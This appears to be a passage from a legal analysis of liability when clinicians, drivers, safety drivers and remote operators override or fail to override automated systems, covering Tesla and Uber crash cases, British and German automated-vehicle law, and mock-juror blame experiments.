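Some diagnostic systems decide without a clinician. IDx-DR, for example, screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Dai and Singh distinguish these autonomous systems from assistive ones, which leave the final decision and responsibility for it to the physician. They write that the developer is responsible for an autonomous system's decisions. In *Sampson*, by contrast, the licence left the final decision to the physicians.

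If a developer accepts liability for its system's decisions, it is safer for a clinic to use the system as intended. Who is liable after a clinician overrides the system depends on the wording of the developer's promise and on general negligence law, but the developer has a strong argument that the promise doesn't cover the clinician's contrary decision. Suppose the system reports that a patient needs to see an eye specialist, and the clinician, believing the image was poor, tells the patient not to bother. If the patient then loses their sight, the developer can point out that its system was right. If the system clears a patient and the clinician refers them anyway, the likely result is only an unnecessary appointment.

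The promise can therefore reduce the clinician's share of the loss almost to zero when they accept a result, while leaving their share unchanged when they override one. A clinician thinking only about liability would never override such a system, however poor the result looked. But the promise might not cover every failure to act. A clinician who knew of symptoms that contradicted a clear result, and did nothing, could still be negligent.

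Contracts between hospitals and developers could address overrides explicitly. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to use their bargaining power. They suggest, for example, that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. An override fits neither category well. Unless the contract mentions overrides, a developer could call a reasonable one misuse, while the hospital could call it a response to bad output.

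In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and wants whoever requires a particular product to be liable for its harmful errors. The proposed shield is for physicians who use the tools as intended. That plainly covers a doctor who follows bad advice, but it is less clear whether it covers one who wrongly rejects the advice. If it does not, the law would reduce the legal risk of agreeing with the machine but not the risk of overriding it.

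## Drivers who take control from an automated car

With an automated car, a court may first have to decide who was driving, whereas a doctor who rejects a machine's advice is clearly still the one treating the patient. A takeover can change who is driving within a fraction of a second. Four American crashes show how prosecutors, juries and manufacturers have dealt with this problem under ordinary driving law. Britain and Germany have special rules for the person in the driving seat, and those rules treat an unrequested takeover quite differently.

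### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for liability. A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains fully responsible for driving. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems, although their names suggest more automation. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help, but it drives itself only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere.

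Automation levels describe what engineers designed a car to do, which a prototype may not be able to do yet. Companies testing cars meant for Level 4 therefore often put someone behind the wheel to watch constantly. That person has the same duty to pay attention as a Tesla owner, even though the test car seems to need much less supervision.

### A bus that did not give way

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus from Google's self-driving project stopped at the right-hand edge of a wide lane in Mountain View, on the same road where a Waymo minivan would later hit a motorcyclist. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, so it had to edge back towards the centre. A bus was approaching from behind on its left. According to the accident report Google filed in California, the test driver saw the bus in the mirror and expected it to slow down or stop. About three seconds later, the Lexus, moving at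 less than 2 miles an hour, hit the side of the bus, which was travelling at about 15. Nobody reported an injury.

This was a missed intervention, because a touch on the brake would have prevented the collision. But a human supervisor adds little protection when the human and the software make the same mistake, as they did here. The test driver was paying attention but wrongly judged that the bus would yield. Google explained that the car had also detected the bus and predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it.

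If someone had sued the driver for negligence, the court would have asked whether a reasonable person would have expected the bus to let the car in, and many people might have. No such lawsuit became public, nor did any penalty for the driver. Google accepted some responsibility because the collision would not have happened if its car had stayed still, and it changed the software to rely less on large vehicles yielding.

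### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, Uber's automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing its classification of Herzberg, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and never correctly predicted Herzberg's path. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. With 0.02 seconds left, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, took the steering wheel, which switched off the automated system. Vasquez braked only after the impact.

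A log of who was in control at the moment of impact would therefore list the human, although she had plainly failed to intervene in time. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and that Vasquez had been distracted by a phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when an automated system usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

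Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

A test driver who followed the Tempe case would have learned that failing to intervene can lead to prosecution. If that affected anyone's behaviour, it would have encouraged drivers to take over early, sometimes unnecessarily. The Waymo driver in Mountain View swerved into the motorcyclist's path seven months after Herzberg's death, although nothing shows that the driver was thinking of the Tempe case.

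### A foot on the accelerator: Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned an ordinary owner in a car sold to the public. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), where she decided which claims could go to a jury.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 miles an hour on roads of that kind. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, while Autopilot kept steering. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it, and the car gave no further alert for about a minute.

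Then McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The road ahead ended in a junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and its emergency brakes did not engage. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert, and the car recorded no reason for the shutoff. The car went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

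McGee overrode the cruise control's speed limit by pressing the accelerator. He did this to go faster, not because he objected to how the car was handling a danger, as a supervisor who grabs the wheel does. The more direct cause of the crash was his failure to look up or brake in time. A mistaken expectation contributed to that failure. McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, even though he knew that he was responsible for driving safely.

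A partial override like this one can leave a driver unsure what the car is still doing. Six years later, the two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brake, even though they had engineers and data to consult.

#### Tesla's share of the blame

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and the evidence against him was strong. Both sides accepted that in the last five seconds he was better able than Tesla to avoid it. He told the emergency operator he hadn't been looking, and admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

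Bloom nevertheless sent the design claim to a jury. A driver's admitted carelessness need not be the only legal cause of an injury. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. Tesla's manual told owners to use automatic steering only on highways and roads with limited access, but the car let McGee turn it on elsewhere. General Motors already confined its comparable system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads. McGee had also collected 23 "strikeouts", in which the car registered him as inattentive, in three months of ownership. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing to use Autopilot.

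In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. It set compensatory damages for the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee's share would have been about $86 million, but the plaintiffs had already settled a separate suit against him, as Fortune (2025) reported before the trial.

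The driver was therefore twice as much at fault as the manufacturer, but the manufacturer faced a $243 million judgment. In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that Tesla had offered no new argument that justified doing so (Electrek, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in summer 2026.

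Much of the argument on appeal is about the $200 million in punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applying that limit to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total Tesla owes to about $170 million.

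The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) goes further and contends that a punitive award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That does not quite follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved, and the driver's greater carelessness doesn't settle that. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, would defeat the award if correct.

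### A house in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, told paramedics that the car was "on Autopilot". The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, identifies the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Data from the car indicated that Butler had engaged the system and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles an hour when it crashed. The street had a speed limit of 30, and through traffic had to turn right.

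It remains unclear why Butler's foot was on the accelerator. Nobody touched the brake in the last minute before the crash. According to an arrest affidavit described in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), Butler said that he had been making a food delivery, changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". He denied having felt ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs.

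Butler acted physically, but perhaps without deciding to override the car. If he had lost consciousness, he pressed the pedal unintentionally. He might also have mistaken one pedal for the other. In either case, he would not have acted because he judged that the machine was wrong, although the car's data could look the same as if he had.

Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter, which in Texas means recklessly causing a death. Texas criminal law generally requires a voluntary act, so if he was unconscious when he pressed the pedal, the prosecution would need to rely on an earlier act. He had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Avila's family has sued Tesla, alleging gross negligence and a failure to warn that its self-driving systems were defective.

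Shepardson (2026) pointed out in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* that the preliminary findings support Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash. But the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. The transport trade publication TTNews reported that the agency expects to do so in its final report, 12 to 24 months after opening the investigation.

### "The driver overrode it"

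Tesla defended itself in both cases by pointing to the driver's override. Within days of the Katy crash, a Tesla vice president wrote on social media that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator. In a motion after the Benavides trial, Tesla (2025) wrote that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'"

When a driver overrides an automated car, the manufacturer gains two arguments against liability. It can argue that the driver's conduct caused the harm, so any fault in the software made no difference. It can also argue that the car was not defective, because it responded to the accelerator as intended.

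The argument about defect has some merit, because drivers need to be able to overrule the car. A car that prevented its driver from accelerating out of the path of a lorry, or resisted the driver's steering, could kill people. If courts held manufacturers liable whenever a driver overrode a system, manufacturers might make overriding harder. Tesla also warned that the verdict would lead companies to abandon safety features for fear of punishment when drivers misuse them.

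But the design of an override can be defective. A car could make it clearer which functions remain active when the driver presses the accelerator, or sound an alarm when it detects an obstacle that it won't brake for. A claimant could also question whether a car should treat a floored pedal as an instruction from an attentive driver when the street ends at a house. Tesla answered such arguments in *Benavides* by saying that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented McGee's crash. That answer depends on the technology of the time, so it gets weaker as cars improve.

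The causation argument is weaker when software hands over control or shuts off just before a crash. Autopilot's shutdown 1.65 seconds before McGee's impact left him no realistic chance to do anything new, and Vasquez's hand reached the wheel far too late to matter. American crash reporting rules account for this by requiring companies to treat a driver assistance system as in use if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash. A court doesn't have to follow that rule, but the reasoning applies equally well to liability, which should depend on whether the human had time to make a difference.

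Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, disputes the wider position behind Tesla's defence, that the person in the driver's seat bears all the responsibility because they can always take over. She argues that this is probably wrong as a description of American law, since product liability and comparative fault (which divides a loss according to blame) both allow a court to hold the manufacturer partly responsible. She also thinks it is wrong in principle, because a partly automated car needs a human and a machine to work together, and the machine's reliability makes the human slower to respond. Manufacturers have added to the problem by advertising their systems as more capable than they are. In 2016, Tesla released a video with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

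One of her examples shows why being able to take control in theory may not be enough. In November 2022 a Tesla on San Francisco's Bay Bridge suddenly changed lanes and stopped. The cars behind could not stop in time, and the eight-car pile-up injured nine people. The driver blamed the software, which was reportedly switched on. Even an alert driver might have needed a second or two to understand what the car was doing and press the accelerator.

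When drivers cannot respond in time, Robertson expects the manufacturer to bear primary liability, perhaps reduced by the driver's own fault. The *Benavides* jury accepted shared responsibility but gave the larger share to the driver. That verdict is compatible with Robertson's view, because McGee would have had ample time to see the junction if he had been watching. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame. The driver's side brought that case, whereas the victims in *Benavides* were outsiders who had never agreed to supervise the car.

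Robertson recommends that courts treat the human and the car as one system when they divide liability. In an override case, a court would then ask what information the car had given the driver, how much time remained and whether the car's earlier behaviour had encouraged inattention. A driver who swerved because the display failed to show that the car had already detected the obstacle would share the blame with whoever designed the display. Soh's argument that control means influence over a risk leads to a similar result.

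None of the four crashes involved a person who saw the danger, considered taking over and held back for fear of being sued. But they show that a Level 2 driver or a test driver who does nothing can expect little legal protection. Vasquez was prosecuted for not watching, and McGee's failure to watch was a large part of the case against him. The manufacturer can blame such a driver for taking control badly or for not taking control. Survey experiments have tested whether people blame drivers equally for each.

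### Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge

The legal position changes when the law allows the person in the driving seat to stop monitoring the car. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls that person the *user-in-charge*. Under the Act, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it and ready to step in. The Act does not use the SAE levels, but a Level 2 system could not qualify because a driver must monitor it.

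While an authorised feature is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from criminal liability for how the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company responsible for the authorised feature. The user keeps other duties, such as making sure that the car is insured and staying fit to drive, which means not sleeping or drinking, because they might have to take over.

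The car makes that request through a *transition demand*, a signal telling the user to take control within a set period. The user must be able to perceive the signal and must have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving itself safely during that period. If the user does not respond, the car must be able to deal with that safely, for instance by stopping. The immunity ends when the period ends, even if the user has not touched the controls, so someone who ignores a transition demand can commit a driving offence.

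A user who takes over without a transition demand immediately loses the immunity and becomes an ordinary driver, subject to the offences of careless and dangerous driving. The immunity still covers whatever the car did earlier. A court would also have to compare the user's driving with that of a careful and competent driver in the same circumstances, including any trouble the car was already in.

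Suppose the user looks up from a film and sees the car approaching debris on a motorway. The car has issued no demand. If the user does nothing and the car hits the debris and then another vehicle, the user has committed no driving offence. If the user swerves and kills a motorcyclist, prosecutors could consider a charge of causing death by careless driving, which carries up to five years in prison, though the user may have a good defence.

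In the operator's calculation, a user who does nothing has an expected criminal liability of zero, so taking over cannot reduce it, however many lives that would save. Of the rules examined so far, this one comes closest to a law that discourages overrides. The effect may still be weak in practice, because few people in a car about to crash would compare criminal penalties before reaching for the wheel. A user might give liability more thought when the only person in danger is outside the car, such as a cyclist.

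Taking control makes less difference to civil liability. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer must compensate people hurt in an accident that the car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the user takes over and crashes carelessly, compulsory motor insurance normally pays the victims too. However, the Act can also cover a user who is hurt while the car is driving itself, whereas a driver who crashes through their own carelessness has nobody to claim against and must rely on any personal cover they have bought.

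These civil rules have been in force since 2021 but have had no practical effect, because Britain has not yet authorised a private car to drive itself. The government plans to bring the main scheme of the 2024 Act, including the immunity, into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, a person using driver assistance in Britain is still the driver.

#### The duty to intervene that Britain rejected

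In a 2018 consultation paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which designed the scheme, asked whether it should be a crime for a user-in-charge to know of a risk of serious injury and fail to take reasonable steps to avert it. The offence would have required actual awareness. A user who looked up from a film and understood the danger would have had to act, but one too absorbed in the film to notice would not have committed the offence.

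Opinions differed, and the Commissions' final report in January 2022 did not recommend the offence. Their scheme rests on the principle that a self-driving car must be safe enough even if its user responds to nothing except a transition demand, so a car that depends on its user to notice hazards does not count as self-driving.

There is a strong moral case for the rejected offence, since braking for a child in the road takes the user almost no effort. But prosecutors would have had to prove what the user saw and understood in a few seconds. Nervous users might have started watching the road and grabbing the wheel whenever the car did something unexpected, leading to unnecessary overrides. A duty to intervene would also have let manufacturers argue, in a new version of the override defence, that the user should have corrected the car's mistake. The immunity makes it much harder to turn users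 into a moral crumple zone, but it also leaves them with no reason under criminal law to help.

In civil law, no English court has decided whether a user-in-charge owes other road users a duty to take over. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Tindall* about a motorist who forgets the handbrake depended on that person having been the driver, and a user-in-charge looks more like a passenger. Victims would seldom need an answer, because the insurer pays them. But an insurer trying to recover its money might argue that a user who had watched the accident develop had a duty to take over.

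### Germany's duty to resume control

German law also allows drivers to look away, but it requires more of them. Under amendments to the Road Traffic Act in force since June 2017, a driver using a highly automated system may turn their attention from the road and the controls, but must stay alert enough to resume control without undue delay. They must take over when the system prompts them, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system properly no longer exist.

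This second trigger has no British equivalent. A German driver cannot simply wait for a signal if other drivers are sounding their horns or the car keeps braking for no reason. But the trigger depends on whether the system is still operating in suitable conditions, so a driver who sees one bad decision by software that otherwise seems to be working might argue that those conditions still existed. Courts also have considerable room to decide what counts as "obvious" to someone who was lawfully reading emails.

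Under German law, the person who switches on the system remains the driver even while the car steers itself. If someone is hurt, the *keeper*, roughly the person who runs the car at their own expense, is liable without proof of fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The driver is also liable unless they show they were not at fault. This presumption of fault applies whether the driver took over or left the system alone, so inaction gives the driver much less of an advantage in civil liability.

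The statute also requires that the driver be able to manually override or switch off the system at any time. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system, and when the system prompts the driver to take over. This log would show whether the driver took control with or without a prompt, and would help a driver who needs to prove that the prompt came too late. It won't show what the driver saw, or what the software would have done if the driver had not intervened.

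### Germany's technical supervisor

A 2021 amendment, in force since July of that year, allows driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't steer and need not watch continuously. If the vehicle meets something it cannot handle within its rules, it stops safely and proposes a way round, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The supervisor evaluates the proposal and either approves it or leaves the vehicle where it is. The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving function promptly when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.

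The law limits the harm a supervisor's mistake can cause. If the supervisor instructs a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and stop, whereas the driver of an ordinary car can override the machine.

The supervisor is not legally the driver, so the presumption of fault does not apply, and an injured person suing the supervisor would have to prove negligence. The keeper must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. It is still easier to blame someone for an approval that leads to a crash than for a refusal that leaves a vehicle standing. The statute reduces the consequences of being blamed, but a cautious supervisor may prefer to refuse, even when the stationary vehicle is holding up an ambulance.

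### Remote operators in the United States

American states make most of the rules on who counts as the driver of an automated vehicle, but have said much less about when a remote operator must intervene. California's regulations define a remote operator as a licensed person who is not in the driver's seat but monitors the vehicle and can communicate with its passengers. The operator may also be able to drive the vehicle or bring it to a safe stop, but need not be. A company that wants to test without anyone inside must maintain a communication link and train its remote operators. These rules took effect in 2018. In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a more detailed version that distinguishes remote drivers, who can control the vehicle, from remote assistants, who only send it guidance.

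Waymo's remote staff mostly answer queries sent by the car, such as which lane is open at a roadworks, and its software determines what to do with the answer. A remote assistant who gives a wrong answer can therefore contribute to a crash without ever taking control. A remote driver who takes over the steering has much more clearly overridden the system, and does so through a video link that may lag or fail.

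Several states have specified who is responsible for traffic violations. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for this purpose while the system is engaged, and Arizona treats the system itself as the driver. These provisions protect passengers from traffic tickets, and probably protect remote staff too while the software is driving. Ordinary negligence and product liability law still determine who pays for an injury, and a remote operator who gave a careless instruction or ignored an urgent request from the car could be named in a lawsuit along with the employer.

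A remote operator's employer will usually pay, and it may also be at fault if it gave each operator too many cars to handle or poor instructions on when to intervene. If the employer also wrote the software, it gains little by arguing that its own operator overrode the system. This argument is more useful when a fleet owner buys the software from one company and hires remote staff through another, because each of the three can blame another's decision.

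## Experiments on who is blamed after an override or a failure to override

Few courts have decided a case about an override, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Participants typically read a *vignette*, a short description of an accident, and rate how far each party is to blame. Researchers change one detail for some participants, such as whether the software agreed with the doctor, and measure how the ratings differ, which they can't do with a real accident.

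Almost all of these experiments concern operators who override the system unnecessarily or fail to intervene when they should. Hardly any test how people judge operators who are right to take over but fail anyway, although the worry about liability is largely about them.

### Supervising a car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) described cars in which a second driver monitors the main driver and corrects errors. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In the first study, 786 Americans each read about two accidents that killed a pedestrian. In one, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. When the second driver is human, the first accident is an unnecessary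 override and the other is a missed intervention.

Participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), lists the averages for a machine that drives while a human supervises, including those from a second study with different participants:

| Study | Human supervisor's error | Rating of the supervisor | Rating of the car or its maker |
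|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unnecessary override | 86.9 | 16.2 |
| 1 | Missed intervention | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| 2 | Unnecessary override | 83.1 | 22.1 |
| 2 | Missed intervention | 70.2 | 59.5 |

Participants blamed a supervisor who swerved needlessly 13 or 14 points more than one who did nothing, but the supervisor who did nothing still got most of the blame. If the ratings in Study 1 were shares of a loss, the supervisor would bear about 84% after the takeover and 56% after inaction. A takeover would then reduce the supervisor's expected liability whenever it cut the chance of harm by more than about a third. This conversion is crude because participants weren't asked to divide a sum of money. It probably also overstates the deterrent, since a justified takeover should attract less blame than a needless one.

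The extra blame for acting also depended on how clear the right choice was. In a third study in the earlier version, the car would kill either one pedestrian or five, whatever the drivers did. Supervisors scored 38 for swerving towards the five and 42 for failing to swerve towards the one.

Awad and colleagues were mainly interested in how much blame the machine receives. When both drivers erred, participants in the first two studies rated the human's blame about 17 points higher than the machine's. A machine that drove badly received a blame rating of 57 when a human supervised it and 68 when another machine did. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient towards manufacturers. But in their largest study, with 2,000 participants, the gap between human and machine was less than 3 points. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites work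 by Franklin and colleagues that found the opposite pattern, with people blaming automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

### Accepting or rejecting a treatment recommendation

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) turned the cancer-drug example from the 2019 JAMA article into an experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read that an AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times larger, and that the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

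The patient was always harmed, so the experiment compares doctors who rejected correct AI advice with doctors who accepted incorrect advice. It includes no doctor who rejected incorrect advice.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, so physicians' opinions matter more there than a juror's would. A higher rating means that the decision seemed more reasonable:

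| AI recommends | Doctor | US public, 2020 | US public, later study | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The journal prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

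In the table, a doctor who gave the standard dose in 2020 scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it. A doctor who gave the larger dose scored 5.09 with the AI's support and 3.87 against its advice. Contradicting the AI lowered the doctor's score by 1.22 points with either dose, but by only 0.42 in the later American sample.

Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would instead strengthen as such systems became common. The two surveys worded the question slightly differently, which may explain some of the fall. The 2020 results also call for caution because the researchers excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension questions, although the pattern remained when they included everyone.

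Existing malpractice law should protect a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice and gives standard care. But in 2020 the mock jurors thought it slightly more reasonable to accept the nonstandard advice, and in the later samples their judgments of the two choices were statistically equivalent.

The ratings cover only cases in which harm occurred. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's overall liability risk also depends on how likely each choice is to harm the patient. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong can reduce that risk by rejecting its advice, even if jurors would judge the doctor more harshly if the treatment failed.

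### Missing a finding that the software flagged

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The accounts they read differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. For the brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient when the AI had detected it, compared with 56% when the radiologist had worked without AI and 50% when the AI had also missed it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that radiologists could be legally worse off missing something AI had found than missing it without AI.

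A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag makes an unnecessary override, while one who accepts a mistaken all-clear misses a needed intervention. The experiment gives little evidence that sharing the software's mistake protects the second radiologist. 2 Minute Medicine noted that the difference between 50% and 56% was not statistically significant.

The researchers also told some participants how often the software was wrong. When the radiologist had dismissed a correct flag, learning how many of the software's flags were false alarms reduced the share of participants siding with the patient from 73% to 49%. When the software had also missed the bleed, learning how rarely its all-clears were wrong reduced the share from 50% to 34%. In the lung cancer version, the effects were smaller and could have been due to chance.

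Telling jurors the error rates may help because it makes them think of patients they never see, like the healthy women in Berz's mammogram example. A juror who knows the false alarm rate can understand why a competent doctor might dismiss a flag.

A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects blame. All 282 participants read that a radiologist had rejected the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed, and that the patient had then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again with it. When the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when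 the radiologist had read it twice.

The second figure is close to the 56% for radiologists without AI in the earlier study, so recording an independent opinion first may remove much of the penalty for disagreeing, at least among mock jurors. Doing so also takes longer, and Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* observed that hospitals would have to weigh the extra time against the efficiency they hope to gain from AI.

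### Surgery by robots

Respondents to the iRobotSurgeon survey judged who was most responsible when a patient was harmed. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) reports 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries, which the researchers collected during 2020 through social networks and a paid online panel. For each of five scenarios, respondents could choose the surgeon, the manufacturer, the hospital or somebody else.

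In one scenario, a surgeon programs a robot correctly and supervises it, but the robot puts a screw in the wrong part of the patient's spine, and 63% blamed the manufacturer. The surgeon may have missed a chance to intervene, but the description omits whether the surgeon could have seen the screw going astray. In another scenario, a robot replaces a patient's hip under a surgeon's supervision. The operation goes to plan but leaves the patient in worse pain, and 46% blamed the surgeon. The surgeon had no error to correct, but had recommended the operation.

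In the last scenario, a robot has developed its own technique for treating pancreatic cancer. The surgeon only refers the patient. The robot decides on the treatment and operates, but cannot manage a complication. Respondents split between the manufacturer (37%), the surgeon (33%) and the hospital (23%).

The researchers took the blame placed on surgeons in the two most autonomous scenarios as support for Elish's moral crumple zone. The survey shows that surgeons still receive some blame when they have no part in the decisions. It can't show whether overriding the robot would have helped or hurt the surgeon, because no surgeon in the scenarios stops an autonomous robot.

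### When a justified takeover fails

To test how people judge failed overrides, researchers would need two groups to read about the same dangerous machine and the same injury. One group would read that the operator took over but failed to prevent the injury, and the other that the operator did nothing. None of the experiments above makes that comparison, and no published one appears to.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) came closest. Its 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to regain control and the car crashed. The story had five versions, each read by 50 people. In one, the driver had been attentive. In the other four, the driver had been distracted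 for a shorter or longer time, by either the entertainment system or daydreaming.

Participants understood that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but still rated them about 10 points more responsible than attentive drivers on a 100-point scale. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility was about 65 points lower for the car and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for the driver.

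These results suggest that people may be unsympathetic to an operator who gets an almost impossible task from a machine. But the driver doesn't gain control in any version, so the results don't show whether people would blame the driver more for seizing the wheel and hitting something else.

In one scenario from the iRobotSurgeon survey, a surgeon operating remotely through a robot cuts a major blood vessel and cannot stop the bleeding. A second surgeon in the room steps in and controls it, but the patient has already lost blood and comes to harm. Most respondents (68%) held the first surgeon most responsible, so at most 32% chose the second. This is mildly reassuring for people who might step in, but the second surgeon took over from a human who had plainly caused the injury. People may be more likely to blame the nearest human when a machine causes the danger.

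Having the last chance to act does not seem to attract blame by itself. In the missed interventions that Awad and colleagues studied, second drivers generally got about the same ratings as main drivers, and in one study their ratings were about 7 points lower. But those second drivers had done nothing, while an operator who takes over changes what happens, and jurors may react differently to that.

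### What a vignette leaves out

Vignettes usually tell participants what a real trial would have to decide, such as whether the software was right or the swerve was a mistake. After the Mountain View crash, by contrast, the only evidence that the Waymo van would have avoided the motorcycle was the company's own simulation. A jury unsure whether an override was necessary might be more forgiving than the participants were, or it might resolve its doubts against the person who overrode the system.

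Real jurors also hear from expert witnesses, and a judge instructs them on legal protections, including the one for doctors who give standard care. The participants in Tobia's experiment heard no rival experts, who might have persuaded them that the AI's nonstandard advice was reckless.

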